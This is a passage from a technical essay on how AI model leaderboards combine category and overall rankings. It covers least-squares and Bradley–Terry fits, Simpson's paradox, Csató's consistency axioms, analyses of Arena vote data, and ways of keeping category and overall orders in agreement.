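A simpler index is enough to show that fitting can bring back the conflict between categories and the overall ranking. Suppose that a model's score is its ability minus the test's difficulty, $a_m - d_b$, and that least squares determines both. Tests x, y and z are in mathematics, and w is in coding:

| Model | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | – | – | 49 |
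| B | – | 51 | – | 51 |
| R | 50 | – | 50 | 90 |
| S | – | 50 | 50 | 10 |

In mathematics, R and S tie on z, A scores one point below R on x, and B scores one point above S on y. If x, y and z are equally hard, abilities of −1 for A, 0 for R and S, and 1 for B fit all six scores exactly. B therefore leads A by 2 in mathematics, as it does in coding.

For the joint fit, setting the average ability to zero makes B's ability the opposite of A's, and S's the opposite of R's, because the table is symmetric around 50. The least squares equations then reduce to

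$$3a_A - a_R = -3, \qquad 5a_R - a_A = 81$$

which gives these abilities:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | +4.7 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −4.7 |
| R | 0 | +40 | +17.1 |
| S | 0 | −40 | −17.1 |

A now leads B by about 9.4 points, although B leads in both categories.

R's 90 in coding accounts for half of this. It makes R look strong, and since R got only 50 on x, x looks hard. A almost matched R on x, so A gets credit for doing well on a hard test. S's 10 in coding has the opposite effect on y, which looks easy, so B's 51 counts for less. In the joint fit, an average model would score 39 on x and 61 on y. If R and S had both scored 50 in coding, B would lead the joint fit by 2, with no change in A's or B's scores.

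Csató's theorem does not cover this example as it stands, because the theorem concerns objects compared with each other and these models have only taken tests. But the cause is the same as in the voting example, where a model's coding results changed how much a writing result against that model was worth.

The joint fit also describes the data badly. It predicts that R will score 67 on both z and w, but R scored 50 and 90. Checking these errors would reveal that one number per model isn't enough here. Ho and colleagues checked their own fit this way. On average, predicted scores explained 71% of the variation in actual scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. Real benchmarks also link many more models than x does, so a single specialist should usually have less influence than R has here.

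### When the gaps are filled by real results

At the best fit, a model's errors sum to zero over the tests it has taken. Its ability is therefore

$$a_m = \text{mean score of } m + \text{mean difficulty of the tests } m \text{ took}$$

When no scores are missing, the second term is the same for every model, so the additive fit ranks models by their mean scores and the conflict disappears.

This works for any two models that took the same tests, even if other models are missing scores. The difference between the two models' abilities then equals the difference between their mean scores. If B had taken x instead of y, R's coding score could not have put A ahead.

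The additive fit satisfies result monotonicity even when some scores are missing, because it is the least squares rating with each test treated as a player and each score as the margin by which a model beat that test.

Publishing an additional score, by contrast, helps a model only if the score is higher than the fit predicted, so a developer does better to withhold a lower score, even one that would look respectable by itself.

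### Benchmarks with different slopes

The ECI's slopes can differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. Between abilities of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models better in this range. Outside it, ARC-AGI scores soon bunch up near 0% or 100%, while WeirdML scores can still distinguish models.

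Slopes also act as weights. When the additive fit includes them, the predicted score is $\alpha_b(a_m - d_b)$, and with a complete table, least squares ranks models by the sum of their scores, each multiplied by its test's slope. If the slopes were fixed in advance, the ranking would use an ordinary weighted mean and meet both demands.

But an index estimates the slopes from the scores, so the weights can change when a model improves. Here is a complete table with two tests:

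| Model | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 51 |
| B | 62 | 42 |
| C | 48 | 66 |
| D | 35 | 41 |

In the best fit, the slope for writing is 1.18 times the slope for coding, which puts A ahead of B. If A's coding score rises from 55 to 58, the slope for writing falls to 0.39 times the slope for coding, and B, which scores higher on coding, moves ahead. A loses its lead because its own score improved, so result monotonicity fails even though no scores are missing.

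The weights swing this far because the two tests are almost uncorrelated, so giving more weight to either one fits the scores about equally well. Most AI benchmarks are strongly correlated, and the ECI uses 59 of them, so I expect its weights to be far steadier.

Estimated slopes can also undermine aggregation consistency, because a fit to the coding tests alone may weight them differently from a fit to all the tests, even when no scores are missing.

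Epoch AI avoids part of the problem in its rankings for mathematics and software engineering by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimating only the models' abilities (*Domain-specific ECI*). In the example with tests x, y, z and w, the same approach would put A ahead by 20.9 points in mathematics and leave B ahead by 2 in coding. Because the categories would then disagree, A's overall lead would not violate consistency. But A's lead in mathematics would come from R's coding score.

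In the additive version, a model's overall ability is the average of its category abilities, weighted by how many tests it took in each. Simpson's paradox can therefore still occur if one model took mostly mathematics tests and another took mostly coding tests.

### Filling in the missing scores

Another option is to predict the missing scores and average the completed table. If the predictions come from the additive fit, this gives the same ranking as the fit itself, because adding scores that match its predictions exactly leaves the best fit unchanged. These are the completed rows for A and B, with predictions in italics:

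| Model | x | y | z | w | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | *66.1* | *54.7* | 49 | 54.7 |
| B | *33.9* | 51 | *45.3* | 51 | 45.3 |

A again leads by 9.4. Half of the scores in these two rows are predictions that depend on R's and S's coding results, so the completed table does not guarantee agreement even though it has no gaps. If the mathematics scores were predicted from mathematics alone, A would get 49 on every test and B would get 51. B would then lead overall, as it does in both categories.

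Predictions can also be consistently too high or too low for one developer's models. Ho and colleagues found that their fit predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where an image was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If a Claude model's coding score were missing, the predicted score used in its place would probably be too low.

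The fit also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty doubles its weight in their fit, even though no model's answers change. They would prefer to fit individual questions, but only total scores are available for many benchmarks.

### Ranking from partial orders

Rank-based methods fill in missing ranks instead of missing scores. Gordienko and colleagues note that Himmi and colleagues developed one in 2024 that uses the Borda count. Ho and colleagues' 2025 index instead keeps the sizes of the score differences.

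A simple way to extend the Borda count to a partial table is to average a model's points over every complete order that agrees with the observed one. Suppose *k* models have taken a test. The model in place *j* then beats an untested model in a share

$$\frac{k + 1 - j}{k + 1}$$

of those orders. On test x, for example, R beats each untested model two thirds of the time and A beats each one third of the time.

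Like the ordinary Borda count on a complete table, this method is both monotone and consistent. Missing scores don't change this, because the number of points available on a test no longer depends on which models took it. In the example, B leads A by 5.3 points to 3.7 in mathematics and by 2 to 1 in coding, so B also leads overall.

Its weakness is that it doesn't account for which models took a test. On each test, an untested model gets half the available points, as if it were average. Suppose a leaderboard has 264 models, and only the five strongest have taken a new, very hard test. The model in fifth place gets about 43 points out of 263, while each of the 259 untested models gets 131.5. A fitted index avoids this by using the five models' other results to estimate how hard the test is. The same kind of estimation is how R's coding score came to affect the order of A and B.

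## How far category and overall rankings disagree in practice

Most of the reversals in the earlier examples come from invented votes and scores. They prove that an overall ranking can contradict its categories, but not that it often does on real leaderboards. Most of the published evidence instead concerns how much the categories disagree with each other.

When each of two models leads in some categories, either can rank higher overall, so a model can come first overall and thirtieth in mathematics without breaking any rule. A true reversal, which breaks aggregation consistency, occurs only when a model leads another in every category but ranks below it overall.

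A true reversal can happen only to a pair of models that every category ranks the same way, so the more the categories disagree, the fewer pairs can be reversed. If two models are equally strong and chance decides their order in each category, three categories will all agree on the order one time in four, but twenty will all agree only about twice in a million.

No study appears to have counted true reversals between categories and an overall ranking. Gordienko and colleagues counted changes of order in HELM's MMLU data, but those came from adding a model, not from combining categories. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models, which Arena collected between April and July 2025 and released with category labels. It found that rankings varied between kinds of request, and sorted groups of requests by how closely each group's ranking matched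 the overall one. Comparing one group at a time can't reveal a reversal, which depends on all the groups.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a method that predicts a separate ranking for each prompt, and treats the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking as the best one on average. A ranking that is best on average can still contain true reversals.

### Rankings by language

Moondra and colleagues used the same release of Arena votes, with 52 models and requests in 116 languages. They had 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties. They fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to all of these votes and another 388 rankings to smaller sets of votes, grouped by language, language family, task, or a combination of these.

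The top five models overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places between the overall ranking and the language-family rankings. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa, and this difference breaks no axiom. Because Grok 4 came last in one family, the overall ranking can't have placed it below a model that it beat in every family.

Some of the movement must be noise, because a group needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking. It takes at least 51 compared pairs to link 52 models, so 50 votes can't show how all of them compare. In an example from Moondra and colleagues, on Italian creative writing, Llama 4 Maverick had beaten GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 had beaten a Nova model. The fit ranked all four, even though neither model in the first pair had been compared with either model in the second.

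The paper's best-known result is that five rankings together "cover" over 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covers 21% at the same error level. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner at least a certain chance of winning, apparently 65% for these figures. The five rankings together cover a vote if any one of them does.

Covering 96% of votes is therefore weak evidence that voters fall into five groups with different preferences. A ranking with large gaps between models gives one side of almost every pair more than a 65% chance of winning. Five such rankings, unrelated to each other or to the votes, would all favour the loser only one time in 32, so together they would cover about 97% of votes. A ranking with large gaps and its exact reverse would cover nearly all of them. The overall ranking covers few votes partly because Arena tends to match models of similar strength, so the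 ranking seldom gives either side a 65% chance.

The abstract and the text also disagree about how many votes cancel out. Two votes cancel if they compare the same two models and have opposite winners. The abstract puts the share at nearly two-thirds of the votes with a winner, and the text at 72.28%. Neither figure shows that voters have conflicting tastes. If the more successful model in a pair wins a share *p* of the votes, a share 2(1 − *p*) cancels. A figure of 72.28% means that the more successful model won about 64% of the time, and two-thirds means that it won 67%. Voters with identical tastes would produce 64% if the models were about 100 Elo points apart. (A smaller mismatch concerns how often the overall ranking gave the winner at least a 70% chance, which is 10.3% of votes in one place and about 11% in another.)

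The comparison with random groups is better evidence. Rankings for language groups had much larger gaps between models than rankings for groups that Moondra and colleagues formed at random. If the random groups were equally small, this rules out small samples as the explanation. Grouping by task alone made little difference, and the task rankings predicted the votes in their own groups about as poorly as the overall ranking did. Arena's coding and mathematics categories are task groups, so they may disagree less than languages do. But task groups also tend to be larger, and a ranking fitted to more votes is less likely to match noise.

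### Different leaders in different categories

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, ranked the 20 best models in the same release separately for each of its 20 largest categories. Seven models led at least one category. The last column gives their overall places in a simulation based on these category rankings:

| Model | Categories led | Those categories' share of votes | Overall place |
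|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 34% | 1 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3 | 20% | 2 |
| o3 | 2 | 5% | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 4% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 2 | 30% | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1 | 3% | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 2% | 8 |

Haghtalab and colleagues wanted the top of a leaderboard to represent users with different needs. They call the top *k* models locally stable if, for every model outside the group, at most 1/*k* of users prefer that model to all *k* models in the group. To test this, they simulated users whose preferences varied around the category rankings, and fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to those users' votes.

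When the scatter was small, the top four and the top five were both unstable. The table suggests that the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the cause. It ranks sixth overall but leads categories with 30% of the votes, so about 30% of the simulated users prefer it to all five models above it. That is more than stability allows, which is a quarter for the top four and a fifth for the top five.

Those users have a reasonable complaint, but the ranking is consistent with its categories. A model that leads one category can't be behind another model in all of them, and four of the five models ranked above the March preview lead a category. The other, Grok 3, came second to the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in two categories, so it beat the preview in both.

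The same reasoning applies to the overall ranking that Moondra and colleagues fitted to the real votes. Its top ten are the seven category leaders, Grok 3, Grok 4 and a May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only the final Gemini 2.5 Pro could lead Grok 3 or the May preview in every category, and it ranks above both overall. Grok 4 came second in one category, behind Llama 4 Maverick. Grok 4, in third place overall, is therefore the only top-ten model that could rank above a model that beat it in all twenty categories, and that model would have to be Llama 4 Maverick, in ninth.

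This check combines two papers that may have handled ties and weights differently, and it covers only the top of the list. Broad categories also allow more reversals, because if a site published only coding, mathematics and writing rankings, many more pairs of models would have the same order in all three.

### A leaderboard that barely changes

In *DashArena*, Wang and Deng (2026) found a much more stable order. They asked seven models to build interactive data dashboards and entered dashboards made by people as an eighth competitor. An AI judge compared the entries in pairs on 120 tasks and produced 3,325 usable verdicts.

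Bradley–Terry, the average win rate, and the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces Bradley–Terry's logistic curve with a normal one, all ranked the eight competitors in the same order. This is unsurprising because the data are almost complete. The eight competitors form 28 pairs, so the 120 tasks allow 3,360 comparisons, 99% of which produced a usable verdict. Bradley–Terry and the average win rate always give the same order on complete data. Complete data within each topic would also rule out true reversals.

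Changing the tasks had slightly more effect. Giving every topic equal weight swapped the ranks of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose confidence intervals overlapped. When Wang and Deng left out one topic at a time, no competitor moved by more than two places, and at least 26 of the 28 pairs kept their order. Replacing the judge with another AI model on a sample of 560 comparisons also preserved the order of 26 pairs.

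Rankings based on fewer tasks were less reliable. Rankings from 25 randomly chosen tasks disagreed with the full ranking on an average of 2.7 pairs of models, compared with 0.8 pairs for 100 tasks. The 0.8 figure understates how unreliable a 100-task ranking is, because the full set has only 120 tasks and the two rankings share most of their data.

### How few votes can change the order

On a crowded leaderboard, very few votes can separate neighbouring models. Oyarhoseini and colleagues searched for the smallest changes that would alter a Bradley–Terry ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, deleting five carefully chosen votes or reversing three was enough to change the leader. In MT-Bench, a smaller set of expert ratings, changing the leader took 46 reversals among 3,355 comparisons.

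They also looked for changes that would move a model far enough above its neighbour that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average.

Random changes barely affected the order. Even the 30 most disruptive vote reversals the researchers could find in the Arena data lowered Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, only from 1 to about 0.985. With 64 models, about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. The ranking as a whole is therefore fairly stable, but a handful of votes could create or remove a reversal between two nearly tied models.

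Removing a whole model had a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the same Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes involving it, 28 other models changed rank, one by ten places. Some of this is a direct effect, since the other models lost their results against the removed one. The rest comes from changes in the estimated strength of their remaining opponents.

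### Would small reversals exceed sampling error?

In the earlier example with four models and leads instead of ties, A led B by about 10 Elo points in both writing and coding, but trailed by about 15 on the pooled votes. To see whether real votes could establish such a reversal, suppose that A and B each have *n* votes against many opponents of similar strength. The standard error of the gap between their ratings is then roughly

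$$174\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}} \approx \frac{491}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ Elo points}$$

Jung and colleagues studied about 5,100 votes per model. About 30% of the requests concerned programming, so each model had roughly 1,500 coding votes. The standard error is therefore about 7 points overall and 13 points in coding. A's overall deficit of 15 points would just exceed two standard errors, but its coding lead of 10 points would be less than one.

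Each model needs about 9,700 votes in the category for a 10-point lead to equal two standard errors. Arena's full data may include that many in its biggest categories. On 22 November 2026, the text board averaged about 43,000 votes per model and its Software & IT Services category averaged about 14,500, so the standard error in that category is around 4 points for a typical model. But new models have fewer votes, most categories are smaller, and Arena's weighting of pairs adds noise.

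A model's lead in each category is usually harder to establish than its overall deficit. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, A trailed by 297 points overall, which would be obvious even in a small sample. But it led by only 11 points in chat and 8 in coding, and both leads would have to be real for the paradox to occur.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) also found, using about 55,000 Arena votes, that many apparent differences in rank were too small to distinguish from chance. The paper let each model's strength vary with features of the request, such as its length, and calculated confidence intervals for the differences in strength. For long requests, the data did not support any definite order among several of the five models in the main example.

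Noise can also hide a reversal. If A is slightly better than B in each of twenty categories, it will probably score lower in at least one of them by chance, and the pair will no longer count as a reversal.

### How to count true reversals

The public Arena votes are too few to confirm small reversals, but they would allow a first count:

1. Put every vote into exactly one category, such as coding, mathematics, creative writing or everything else. Overlapping labels and unlabelled votes can cause reversals by themselves.
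2. Fit a Bradley–Terry ranking to each category and another to all the votes, treating ties and weights in the same way each time. Keep only models that a chain of votes connects in every category.
3. Find the pairs that all the categories rank in the same order, and count how many of them the overall ranking reverses. With 53 models there are 1,378 pairs to check.
4. Repeat the count on many random resamples of the votes to see which reversals persist.

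The number of reversals should be reported as a share of the pairs on which the categories agree. Ten reversals are a much bigger problem among 200 such pairs than among 1,000.

Searching so many pairs will turn up some reversals by luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) similarly argues that sorting noisy leaderboard scores creates a selection effect that a single model's standard error doesn't capture. One safeguard is to look for reversals in half of the votes and test them on the other half. Another is to simulate votes in which each model has the same strength in every category, keeping the real number of comparisons between each pair of models. If the real votes contain many more reversals than the simulated ones, differences between coding and writing ability are a likely cause.

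For each reversal that persists, the analyst could then check what share of each model's votes came from each category. If the shares differ greatly between the two models, Simpson's paradox may explain the reversal. If the shares are nearly the same, the opponents each model faced are the more likely cause.

Counting the disagreements between category and overall rankings in the 2025 release would probably understate the problem on Arena's full board. The release covers only about three months, so its models probably received more similar mixes of requests than models from different years did.

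## Ways to keep both demands, and what each costs

Csató's theorem rules out only methods that are aggregation consistent and also self-consistent on the pooled votes. A leaderboard operator who finds true reversals can therefore avoid them in several ways, each of which gives up something different.

### Averaging the category ratings

The most direct remedy is to keep the category labels. The operator fits Bradley–Terry to each category separately, which gives model *i* a rating $R_{ic}$ in category *c*, and then averages the ratings with fixed positive weights:

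$$S_i = \sum_c w_c R_{ic}$$

Aggregation consistency follows as it did for benchmark scores. The gap $S_A - S_B$ is the weighted sum of the category gaps, so A leads overall if no category gap is negative and at least one is positive.

Result monotonicity follows from the electrical network argument. When A does better in a coding vote, A's coding rating rises at least as much as any other model's. Ratings in other categories don't change, so A's average also rises at least as much as any other model's. If the request is also labeled mathematics, the same reasoning applies to the mathematics ratings. An added win can't hurt A either, because it can't hurt A within any category.

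In the earlier four-model example with leads instead of ties, A now leads B by 10 points overall, as it does in both categories. In the Simpson's paradox example, A leads B by about 10 points instead of trailing by 297.

Ranking each category separately loses self-consistency on the pooled votes. In the writing ranking, B gets no credit for a draw against a model that is strong at coding. Each category ranking is still self-consistent, so the loss matters only to someone who thinks a model has one strength for all requests.

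A more practical problem is that the result depends on how the operator divides tasks into categories, as it does with averages of benchmark scores. Suppose A leads B by 30 points in coding and trails by 20 in writing. With equal weights, A leads by 5 overall. If the operator splits writing into two categories and A trails by 20 in both, A's average margin becomes (30 − 20 − 20)/3, so A trails by 3.3.

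The operator can prevent this by dividing the writing category's old weight between the two new categories. *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (Seven, 2026) makes this a formal requirement for combining a chess player's ratings at different speeds of play.

Adjusting the weights is not always enough, because a category rating is itself a pooled rating. If the two categories in the four-model example were fiction and non-fiction, A would lead B in both but trail by 15 points in a single writing category that pooled their votes. Averaging guarantees agreement only with the categories that the operator fits separately. To extend the guarantee to fiction and non-fiction, the operator has to make the writing rating an average of those two ratings.

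Pooled rankings also have weights, but the site's visitors set them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues report in *Chatbot Arena* that coding accounted for 280,000 of Arena's 1.5 million votes in 2024, or 19%. By November 2026, a third of the votes were in Software & IT Services, a related but not identical category. With fixed weights, the ranking measures the same thing even when visitors' requests change. Raman and colleagues point out that a higher weight on a capability gives developers more reason to improve it, so the choice of weights may also affect the models.

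### Small and overlapping categories

Averaging category ratings equally loses precision when some categories have far fewer votes than others. Suppose each model has 8,000 coding votes, 1,500 mathematics votes and 500 writing votes. By the earlier rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap between two models is about 5 points in a pooled fit. It is nearly 9 in the equal-weight average because the writing rating is so noisy. The average is about as precise as a pooled fit to 3,200 votes, roughly a third of the 10,000 collected.

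Weighting each category by its number of votes would bring the standard error back to 5, but coding would then make up 80% of the overall rating. The weights must also stay fixed. If they change with the vote counts, a model that beats a very weak opponent in writing barely raises its writing rating but increases the weight of writing in its overall rating. If writing is its worse category, the win can lower its place.

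Finer categories make the noise worse. Jung and colleagues sorted Arena's requests into 100 to 600 clusters and found that the chance of two models' score distributions overlapping grew nearly linearly with the number of clusters.

A common way to steady a small category is to pull its ratings towards the average. *SocialGym* (2026), which tests language models in multi-player games, does this when it fits a separate Bradley–Terry model for each game. Each fit has 54 to 90 episodes per model, against 1,012 for the overall fit, so the ratings for single games stay closer to the starting value of 1,000. If an operator averaged such ratings, a small category would count for less than its stated weight, because the gaps between its ratings have shrunk.

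*Low Rank for Rank* (2026) also warns that separate fits can be unstable when a task has few or uneven comparisons. It instead fits the tasks together, assuming that they share a simple underlying structure. This reduces noise, but coding votes can then affect the writing ratings. An average of the fitted ratings would still agree with the categories, but the network proof of result monotonicity would no longer apply.

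Overlapping labels can make a ranking based on pooled votes inconsistent, but not one based on the average. In the earlier example with seven votes, A leads 3–2 in both categories, so it also leads on average, even though B won four of the seven votes. The average counts A's three wins twice. It also leaves out unlabelled requests unless the operator gives them their own category.

### Ratings, strengths or win rates

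An average of Elo ratings treats a gain of one point as equally valuable at every level. Seven argues that this is wrong if the result is meant to be an Elo rating, because 400 points stand for a tenfold difference in strength. The alternative is to turn each rating into a strength, average the strengths and convert back:

$$C_i = 400 \log_{10} \sum_c w_c\,10^{R_{ic}/400}$$

where the weights sum to 1. Ratings of 1,600 and 1,200 then combine to 1,496 instead of 1,400, so the rule favours specialists.

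Seven's rule is aggregation consistent, but it requires all the ratings to be on a common scale already, so a leaderboard that fits its categories separately should probably avoid it. The zero point of a Bradley–Terry fit is arbitrary. Adding 400 points to every coding rating doesn't change the ranking under a plain average, but under Seven's rule it multiplies the weight of coding by ten.

It can also violate result monotonicity. Suppose there are three models, A, B and C, and each category's ratings average zero. In writing, A has met B and C, but B and C have never met. B stands 400 points above A, and A is level with C:

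| | Coding | Writing before | Writing after | Combined before | Combined after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +300 | −133 | −100 | 193 | 196 |
| B | +40 | +267 | +300 | 188 | 215 |

A then improves from winning 50% of its writing votes against C to winning 64%. This raises the writing ratings of both A and B by 33 points, because the fit links B to C only through A. But B's writing strength is ten times A's, so the same rise in rating adds ten times as much to B's strength. A led B by 5 points overall before it improved and trails by 19 afterwards. With a plain average of ratings, the gap would not have changed.

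Raman and colleagues use a third measure, the weighted category win rate. If a share $w_c$ of requests comes from category *c*, A's chance of beating B on a random request is

$$\sum_c w_c\,P(R_{Ac} - R_{Bc})$$

In general, a single rating per model cannot reproduce these chances, because an average of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. A pooled Bradley–Terry fit therefore adds the assumption that one number describes each model.

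The two approaches can give quite different results. Suppose X leads Y by 400 points in two categories and trails by 800 in a third. The average gap is zero, but X wins 91% of the votes in each of the first two categories and 1% in the third, or 61% overall. The win rate is the better guide for someone who wants to know which model's answers voters will prefer more often.

Win rates between pairs can form a cycle, however. Seven gives an example with these ratings at three speeds of play:

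| Player | Classical | Rapid | Blitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2,800 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Y | 2,400 | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| Z | 2,000 | 2,800 | 2,400 |

If the speed is chosen at random, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with a 61% chance.

In their theory of how developers compete, Raman and colleagues average each developer's win rate over all its rivals, which always produces a ranking. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* defines the same quantity for a single fit as the "round-robin winning percentage", the share of games a team would win if it played every other team equally often. A weighted average of these percentages is aggregation consistent, because the percentages rank models within each category in the same order as the ratings. But this average, like the mean win rate, depends on which models are on the list.

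It can also fail result monotonicity. Suppose that in writing, A is rated 400 points above a group of models and B is level with the group, but B has met only A, so B's rating rises whenever A's does. If better results against the group raise A's rating by 100 points, A's fitted chance of beating each member rises from 91% to 95%, while B's rises from 50% to 64%. B can then overtake A overall if B is better at coding. This can't happen when every pair has met equally often within each category, because the percentages are then the models' actual win rates.

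### Comparing every pair equally often

Collecting the same number of votes for every pair of models within each category can remove the conflict without changing the ranking method. The number can differ between categories, for example 30 votes per pair in coding and 10 in writing. Every pair then also has the same number of votes in the pooled data, and Csató shows that the row sum and least squares methods satisfy both demands on such data.

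So does Bradley–Terry. If every pair has met *m* times, adding *m*/2 to both sides of model *i*'s fitting equation gives

$$m\sum_{\text{all } j} P(\theta_i - \theta_j) = w_i + \frac{m}{2}$$

where the sum now includes *i* itself. The left side is the same increasing function of strength for every model, so a stronger model always has more wins. Wins add up across categories, so a model that leads another in every category also leads overall. Counting wins is also the norm in balanced sports tournaments, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) notes, and Bradley–Terry extends it to tournaments where competitors face different opponents.

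This isn't feasible on a board the size of Arena's. With 427 models and eight categories, even 20 votes per pair in each category would take 14.6 million votes, while the text board had 9.2 million in November 2026. Many of those models no longer appear in battles, so they can't gain more votes.

A smaller board could do this. Fifty models with 200 votes per pair in each of eight categories would need just under 2 million votes. Each model would have 9,800 votes per category, enough for a 10-point lead to equal two standard errors. But every new model would need 80,000 votes before it could join the complete table. The site would also have to classify each request before choosing which models answer it, and wait for enough requests in the rarer categories.

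Equal matchmaking also uses votes on contests with an obvious winner. When one model has a 95% chance of winning, a vote gives about a fifth as much information about the gap between the two models as a vote between equals. According to Haghtalab and colleagues, Arena's original method favoured pairs whose votes would most reduce uncertainty in the ratings.

Even a complete design is hard to maintain. *GENSTRAT* (2026), in which models play strategic games for chips, began in April with nine models that all played one another. Three models added in September played only some of the others. The missing pairings did no visible harm, since a fit to the April games alone ranked the original nine in the same order as a fit to all the games.

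Weighting can sometimes replace equal matchmaking. If every pair has met at least once in every category, the operator can count each pair's win rate in each category as one comparison, both in the category fits and in the overall fit. The weighted data are then complete, so the rankings agree. But the rankings become noisier, because a pair with two writing votes counts as much as a pair with two thousand.

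### Asking for agreement only when the categories match

Another option is to weaken the consistency requirement. Result consistency, which Csató introduced, requires the overall ranking to agree with the categories only when they have the same comparison structure, for example when writing has twice as many votes as coding for every pair of models.

Least squares satisfies this condition. Suppose writing has *k* votes for every coding vote, and let *q* be the coding ratings and *q′* the writing ratings. Adding the two sets of equations gives

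$$\sum_j m_{ij}\bigl[(q_i + kq'_i) - (q_j + kq'_j)\bigr] = s_i + s'_i$$

Pooling the votes gives $(1+k)m_{ij}$ comparisons for each pair, so the pooled rating is $(q_i + kq'_i)/(1+k)$. This averages the category ratings with the same weights for every model, so a model that leads in both categories leads overall.

Bradley–Terry fails even this weaker condition. Here every pair that has met has 100 votes in each category, with the first model's wins first:

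| Pair | Coding | Writing | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 50–50 | 90–10 | 140–60 |
| C and D | 90–10 | 50–50 | 140–60 |
| B and D | 88–12 | 88–12 | 176–24 |

A's lead over B is A's lead over C plus C's lead over D, minus B's lead over D. In each category this is 382 − 346, so A leads by 36 Elo points. On the pooled votes it is 147 + 147 − 346, so A trails by 52. The order reverses because pooling averages the win rates. Win rates of 50% and 90% average to 70%, which corresponds to a gap of 147 points, while the rating gaps for 50% and 90% average to 191. More votes in the same proportions would not change the result.

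A site that pairs models without regard to the request will collect votes in roughly proportional numbers, as in this example. Fair matchmaking therefore doesn't protect a pooled Bradley–Terry ranking if many pairs have never been compared. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) also shows that statistical models of this general type fail some consistency conditions from social choice theory and don't always follow the majority.

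Switching to least squares means that an extra win can lower a model's rating. This is less of a problem when results have real margins of victory. *GENSTRAT* fits its ranking to the number of chips won, because the models were told to maximize it. A Bradley–Terry fit to wins alone gave a noticeably different order, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and favoured models that often won by small margins.

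The generalized row sum, a compromise between the row sum and least squares, has a setting for how much the strength of opponents counts. If this setting is fixed, the method can violate result consistency. In one of Csató's examples, A and B tie, but pooling the data with an exact copy puts A ahead, because the same setting has a stronger effect on twice as many comparisons. The method satisfies result consistency if the setting is inversely proportional to the largest number of comparisons between any two models.

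### Weakening the other axioms

Csató also considers weak self-consistency, which lets two models with the same results tie even if one faced stronger opponents. The row sum satisfies this condition because if each of one model's results is at least as good as the other model's matching result, its total is at least as high. The row sum is also aggregation consistent, so it meets both demands for any set of votes.

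But the weakened axiom removes the main reason for using ratings, and Csató says the axiom has little significance. On a site that matches models of similar strength, the best models would lose almost as often as they win, which would hide how good they are. Swiss-system chess tournaments, which pair players with similar records, have the same problem.

A more useful result comes from weakening independence of irrelevant matches. A macrovertex, a concept Csató takes from Chebotarev, is a group of models that have all met each outside model equally often. If A, B and C have each met D twice, E once and F never, they form a macrovertex, however many votes they have had among themselves. Two weaker forms of independence apply to such groups:

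- Macrovertex autonomy: votes between outsiders don't affect the order within the group.
- Macrovertex independence: votes within the group don't affect the order of the outsiders.

Least squares satisfies both demands, as well as self-consistency. To see why autonomy holds, suppose that votes between outsiders change, and that A's rating rises the most within the group and B's the least. When we subtract B's equation from A's, the changes in the outsiders' ratings cancel, because A and B have the same number of votes against each outsider. The remaining terms are A's rise relative to the rest of the group and the rest's rise relative to B. None of these terms is negative and they add up to zero, so each must be zero. The ratings of all members that have met outsiders therefore change by the same amount, and their order stays the same.

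Bradley–Terry can fail autonomy. Suppose A, B and C have each had 100 votes against D and 100 against E. A and C each won half of their 200 votes, and B won 117. A also beat C in 90 votes out of 100, and there are no votes between B and either of them. With enough votes between D and E, the fitted ratings of those two can be equal or about 700 points apart, depending on the results. A leads B by 12 points if D and E are rated equal, but B leads A by 31 if they are about 700 points apart.

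But Bradley–Terry is consistent for a macrovertex of just two models, because it ranks them by their wins. If A and B form a macrovertex within each category, and every category ranks A above B, then the overall ranking does too, however uneven the other models' schedules are.

An operator could use this to guarantee agreement among the leading models, where readers care most. For example, the top ten models could each be compared with one another and with the same 20 reference models, with 100 votes per pair in each of eight categories. This would take 196,000 votes, about 2% of the total on Arena's text board. The ranking would have to leave out these ten models' other votes, or weight the votes so that the schedules stay equal. The standard error would still be about 9 points in each category, so the guarantee would apply to the published order, but the order of closely scored models would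 still be unreliable.

### Publishing less than a full ranking

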